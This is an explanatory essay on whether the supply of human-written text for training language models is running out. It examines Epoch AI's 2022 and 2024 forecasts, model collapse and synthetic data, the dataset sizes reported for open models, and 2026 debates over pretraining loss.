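Villalobos told Nature that a stock of text ten times larger would allow only about three more years of scaling. Synthetic data could avoid this limit because developers can generate more of it as they get more compute. Epoch listed this possibility in 2022 but left it out of its calculations.

The main worry already appeared in the comments on the LessWrong version of Villalobos and colleagues' announcement, where one reader predicted that text from language models would fill the internet and that later models would learn the earlier ones' quirks. The same thing had happened in machine translation, where website owners published Google's translations and developers then collected them as training data. Another reader replied that a classifier could remove any machine-written text that was bad enough to matter, but later withdrew the argument.

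Shumailov and colleagues, including Papernot, named the problem "model collapse" in 2023. They trained a small language model from Meta on text, had it write new text, and trained the next generation on that. As they repeated the process, the output got steadily worse. Quach describes a passage about church architecture that ended up as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Papernot explained in the University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn* that errors build up because each generation overrepresents what is common and loses what is rare.

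The experiment showed that this can happen, but its conditions were unusually harsh, because developers don't normally discard their human text when they generate new text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that performance deteriorated when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but remained stable when they added it to the earlier data. Model collapse is therefore a good argument against training only on a model's own output, but not against using synthetic data in general.

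In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to test whether synthetic text improves pretraining. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and training only on generated textbooks was clearly worse in many areas. They found signs of collapse with the textbooks but none with the rephrased text. So synthetic text can make human text go much further, but these results give little reason to think it can replace human text.

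*Kimi K2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared rephrasing training text with repeating it. The researchers trained an early version of the Kimi K2 model on a set of factual texts in two ways, then tested it on short factual questions. The model answered about 24% correctly after ten passes over the original texts, and about 29% after one pass over ten different rephrasings of each. The rephrasings added no new facts, but they helped the model absorb more of the facts in the originals.

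Synthetic data can add something new when a computer can check the answers. A program can verify a proof or run code, so developers can discard wrong answers and train on correct ones, even if no person wrote them. Nature gives the example of AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples without any human demonstrations. History and most other subjects that people write about online have no comparable check, so models still depend on human text for new information about them.

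## What did Epoch change in 2024, and had the text run out by 2026?

In June 2024 the same six authors revised their paper and moved the central date for running out of text from 2024 to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The new version, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, has a single forecast for all usable public human-written text instead of separate ones for high- and low-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues also wrote that their first paper had predicted full use of high-quality text "by 2024".

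### Where the extra text came from

The new estimate starts from the indexed web, the part of the web that search engines cover. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a measure of its size and estimated that it holds 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token:

$$\frac{250 \text{ billion} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

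Epoch's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each input, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The weakest input is the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The method used to estimate it also implies that Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, which Epoch found counterintuitive. Epoch also estimated how much text internet users upload, and got 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach. That figure is an upper bound, so it is consistent with the 510 trillion estimate but is only weak evidence for it.

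Two adjustments turn this raw stock into the effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse. They then multiplied the usable text by 2 to 5 to account for repeated passes. The experiments on repetition allowed for a factor of up to 15, but reaching it would take an impractical number of passes. With the geometric midpoints of both ranges, the calculation is roughly

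$$510 \times 0.2 \times 3.2 \approx 320 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The published figure is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

In their summary of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues attributed the increase to other researchers' experiments with filtered web text and repeated passes. Accepting more web text raised the stock of good text about fivefold from roughly 10 trillion tokens (the old 9 trillion words), and repeated passes multiplied that by 2 to 5. Together, those factors give only 100 to 250 trillion tokens, so at least one of them is too low to explain the new median of 510 trillion. It is probably the fivefold increase, because even if repeated passes multiplied the stock by 5, reaching the median would take about 100 trillion tokens of good text, ten times the old estimate.

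Epoch's estimate of the available text grew because in 2024 it counted the whole indexed web, which is about four times as large as Common Crawl, and accepted a larger share of it. Epoch hadn't found that the web was much bigger than it thought. Its estimate for Common Crawl rose only from 120 trillion tokens (96 trillion words) in 2022 to 130 trillion tokens in 2024.

The 2024 revision also changed the definition of exhaustion by counting repeated passes over the same text as supply. A developer now exhausts the stock only when it needs more tokens than several passes over all the usable text can provide. Under the old definition, the stock would be about 100 trillion distinct tokens, not 300 trillion.

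### How quickly developers would use it

The revision put the largest datasets of 2024 at around 10 trillion tokens and estimated that datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, much faster than the 69% a year assumed in 2022. If the stock grows by 5% a year, the middle of Epoch's range, the two meet after

$$t = \frac{\ln(300/10)}{\ln(2.4/1.05)} \approx 4.1 \text{ years}$$

This calculation gives 2028, the same as the published median, so the revision doesn't have the first paper's unexplained gap between inputs and dates. (Epoch gave equal weight to a compute projection, which follows nearly the same path until about 2030.) Without repeated passes, the calculation gives 2027. In the published projection, the training run that exhausts the stock uses about 400 trillion tokens and $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations.

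All of this assumes compute-optimal training, and overtraining brings the date forward. Epoch called a model overtrained by 5x if it has five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, or about 100 instead of 20. With a fixed amount of compute $C$, more tokens mean fewer parameters, so overtraining by a factor of $k$ increases the dataset only by the square root of $k$:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20k}{6}\,C}$$

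Overtraining by 5x takes 2.2 times as much text, which is nearly a year of growth in training data, and moves the date to 2027. Overtraining by 100x takes ten times as much text and moves it to 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by about 10x and the 8-billion-parameter version by nearly 100x. Epoch calculated that overtraining by up to 100x could be profitable, but considered 5x a reasonable choice. Developers overtrain their largest models less because it costs more. The 2025 date is best read as an extreme case, because it would have required a developer to spend one of the largest budgets in the world on a model a tenth of the optimal size.

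Villalobos and colleagues didn't expect progress to stop when datasets grew as large as the stock of text. Developers could keep making models larger without adding text, which reduces the size penalty in DeepMind's loss formula but not the data penalty. Epoch estimated that this could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off. After 2030, developers would need synthetic data, other kinds of data or better data efficiency, and Epoch expected such efforts to succeed. It was less hopeful about paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

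### Two forecasts that share a year

The year 2026 is the end of the first forecast's range and the start of the second's, which makes the two easy to confuse.

| | 2022 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Text counted | High-quality text | All usable public text, including the value of repeated passes |
| Size of the stock | 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens) | 300 trillion tokens |
| Central year | 2024 | 2028 |
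| Range | 2023 to 2025 (90%), rounded to "before 2026" | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

The mix-up continued in August 2026. *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, said public text would run out between 2026 and 2032 and high-quality text might run out as early as 2026, two years before public text as a whole. The date for high-quality text comes from the paper Epoch had replaced, and the two-year gap apparently comes from subtracting the end of the old forecast's range from the middle of the new one's.

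### The datasets developers reported

Several developers of open models publish the size of their training data, which allows a rough test of the 2022 forecast. Since Meta released Llama 3, three Chinese companies have reported larger datasets than Llama 3's: Alibaba (for Qwen3), Z.ai (for GLM-5) and DeepSeek (for DeepSeek-V4). The last column of the table shows growth of 69% a year from Epoch's starting point of 2 trillion words in October 2022.

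| Model | Released | Tokens, trillion | Words, trillion | Projected in 2022, trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 29 | 7.4 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 23 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | over 32 | about 26 | 12.5 |

Llama 3's training dataset exceeded the median estimate of 9 trillion words in April 2024, within months of Epoch's central date. The other three exceeded the upper bound of 17 trillion, and would still have exceeded it if the stock had grown by 4.5% a year since 2022. Since a developer can't train on more distinct text than exists, either Epoch's estimate was too low or the datasets contain material it left out.

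Both are probably true. These datasets mix many languages with code, synthetic text and perhaps repeated text. Qwen3's dataset covers 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba's own models generated trillions of its tokens. The conversion rate of 0.8 words per token is meant for English prose and is unreliable for Chinese or code. If a quarter of Llama 3's dataset fell outside Epoch's definition, the rest would be no larger than the median estimate. DeepSeek-V4's dataset would drop below the upper bound if about a third of it fell outside the definition, and below the median if about two thirds did. A third is quite possible, so the evidence against the median is stronger than that against the upper bound.

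The leading closed labs don't publish dataset sizes. Villalobos and colleagues inferred training datasets of about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from estimates of the models' training compute, assuming compute-optimal training. If that is right, the largest datasets had already reached 10 trillion words by the end of 2023.

All four reported datasets are two to four times larger than the 2022 projection for their dates. Starting from Llama 3, the 2024 projection's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year gives 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, exactly the size of Qwen3's dataset, but 86 trillion in April 2026, when DeepSeek reported just over 32 trillion. A few models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, and closed laboratories may have used more text. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek datasets are each about a third of the 100 trillion distinct tokens that Epoch thought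 were usable.

One possible reason is that developers haven't needed more. According to a passage discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with no more than $10^{26}$ operations, including reinforcement learning. That is at most a five-hundredth of the compute at which Epoch expected the stock to run out. To reach that level by 2028, the largest training runs would have had to pass $10^{27}$ operations by about 2026.

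At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{26}$ operations needs 18 trillion tokens. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, assumed 60 or 120 tokens per parameter for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Those ratios give 32 or 45 trillion tokens, still well short of 100 trillion. Nesov also guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than $10^{26}$ operations, so we can't tell from these figures how much text the most demanding runs need.

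### Did progress slow for lack of data?

A shortage could also show up as models that stop getting better at predicting text. On 10 November 2026, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) described a Stanford study that found scaling was hitting limits. Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record of pretraining. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

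The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These values correspond to probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the typical correct token.

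Most of this improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

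Those flat years include 2024, when Epoch had expected good text to run out, but they fit a problem specific to OpenAI better than a general shortage of text. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A general shortage should also have held back Anthropic, but its loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary of METR's comments. The companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

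The rapid fall in 2026 is good evidence that pretraining was still improving models. It is weaker evidence about the supply of human text, because OpenAI didn't say how many tokens it used, how often it repeated them or how many were synthetic. The test text was OpenAI's own code, and developers can check synthetic code automatically, so a model could keep improving at code while good prose ran short. Raschka wanted to see the same plot against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger budgets from that of better methods or data. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

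In December, Anthropic's chief science officer answered OpenAI with his own company's curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that pretraining loss can miss a large part of progress because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149 and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

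Capabilities improved faster during OpenAI's flat years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, found that three of four measures sped up. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on. So AI progress as a whole didn't slow, whatever was happening to the supply of text.

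### Where text is still scarce

The better argument for scarcity is about particular kinds of text, and it starts with how much good data matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes reduced it only 3.7-fold. The gain from data came from broader scraping and better extraction and filtering, which suggests that developers have a lot to lose if they run out of good text. However, the largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$. A compute-optimal run with $10^{19}$ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when good text is short.

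People may also be writing less of the text that models learn most from. According to 爱范儿, monthly questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other, fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, because programmers ask AI instead. Epoch's models assumed that each internet user produces a constant amount of text. A fall like this barely changes a stock of hundreds of trillions of tokens, but it matters for new software, which old answers can't cover.

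Text in languages other than English can be much scarcer. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share applies to Epoch's estimate of 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, under 7 trillion are Chinese, of which perhaps 0.7 to 2.7 trillion are usable. That usable text would be less than a tenth the size of the dataset DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4.
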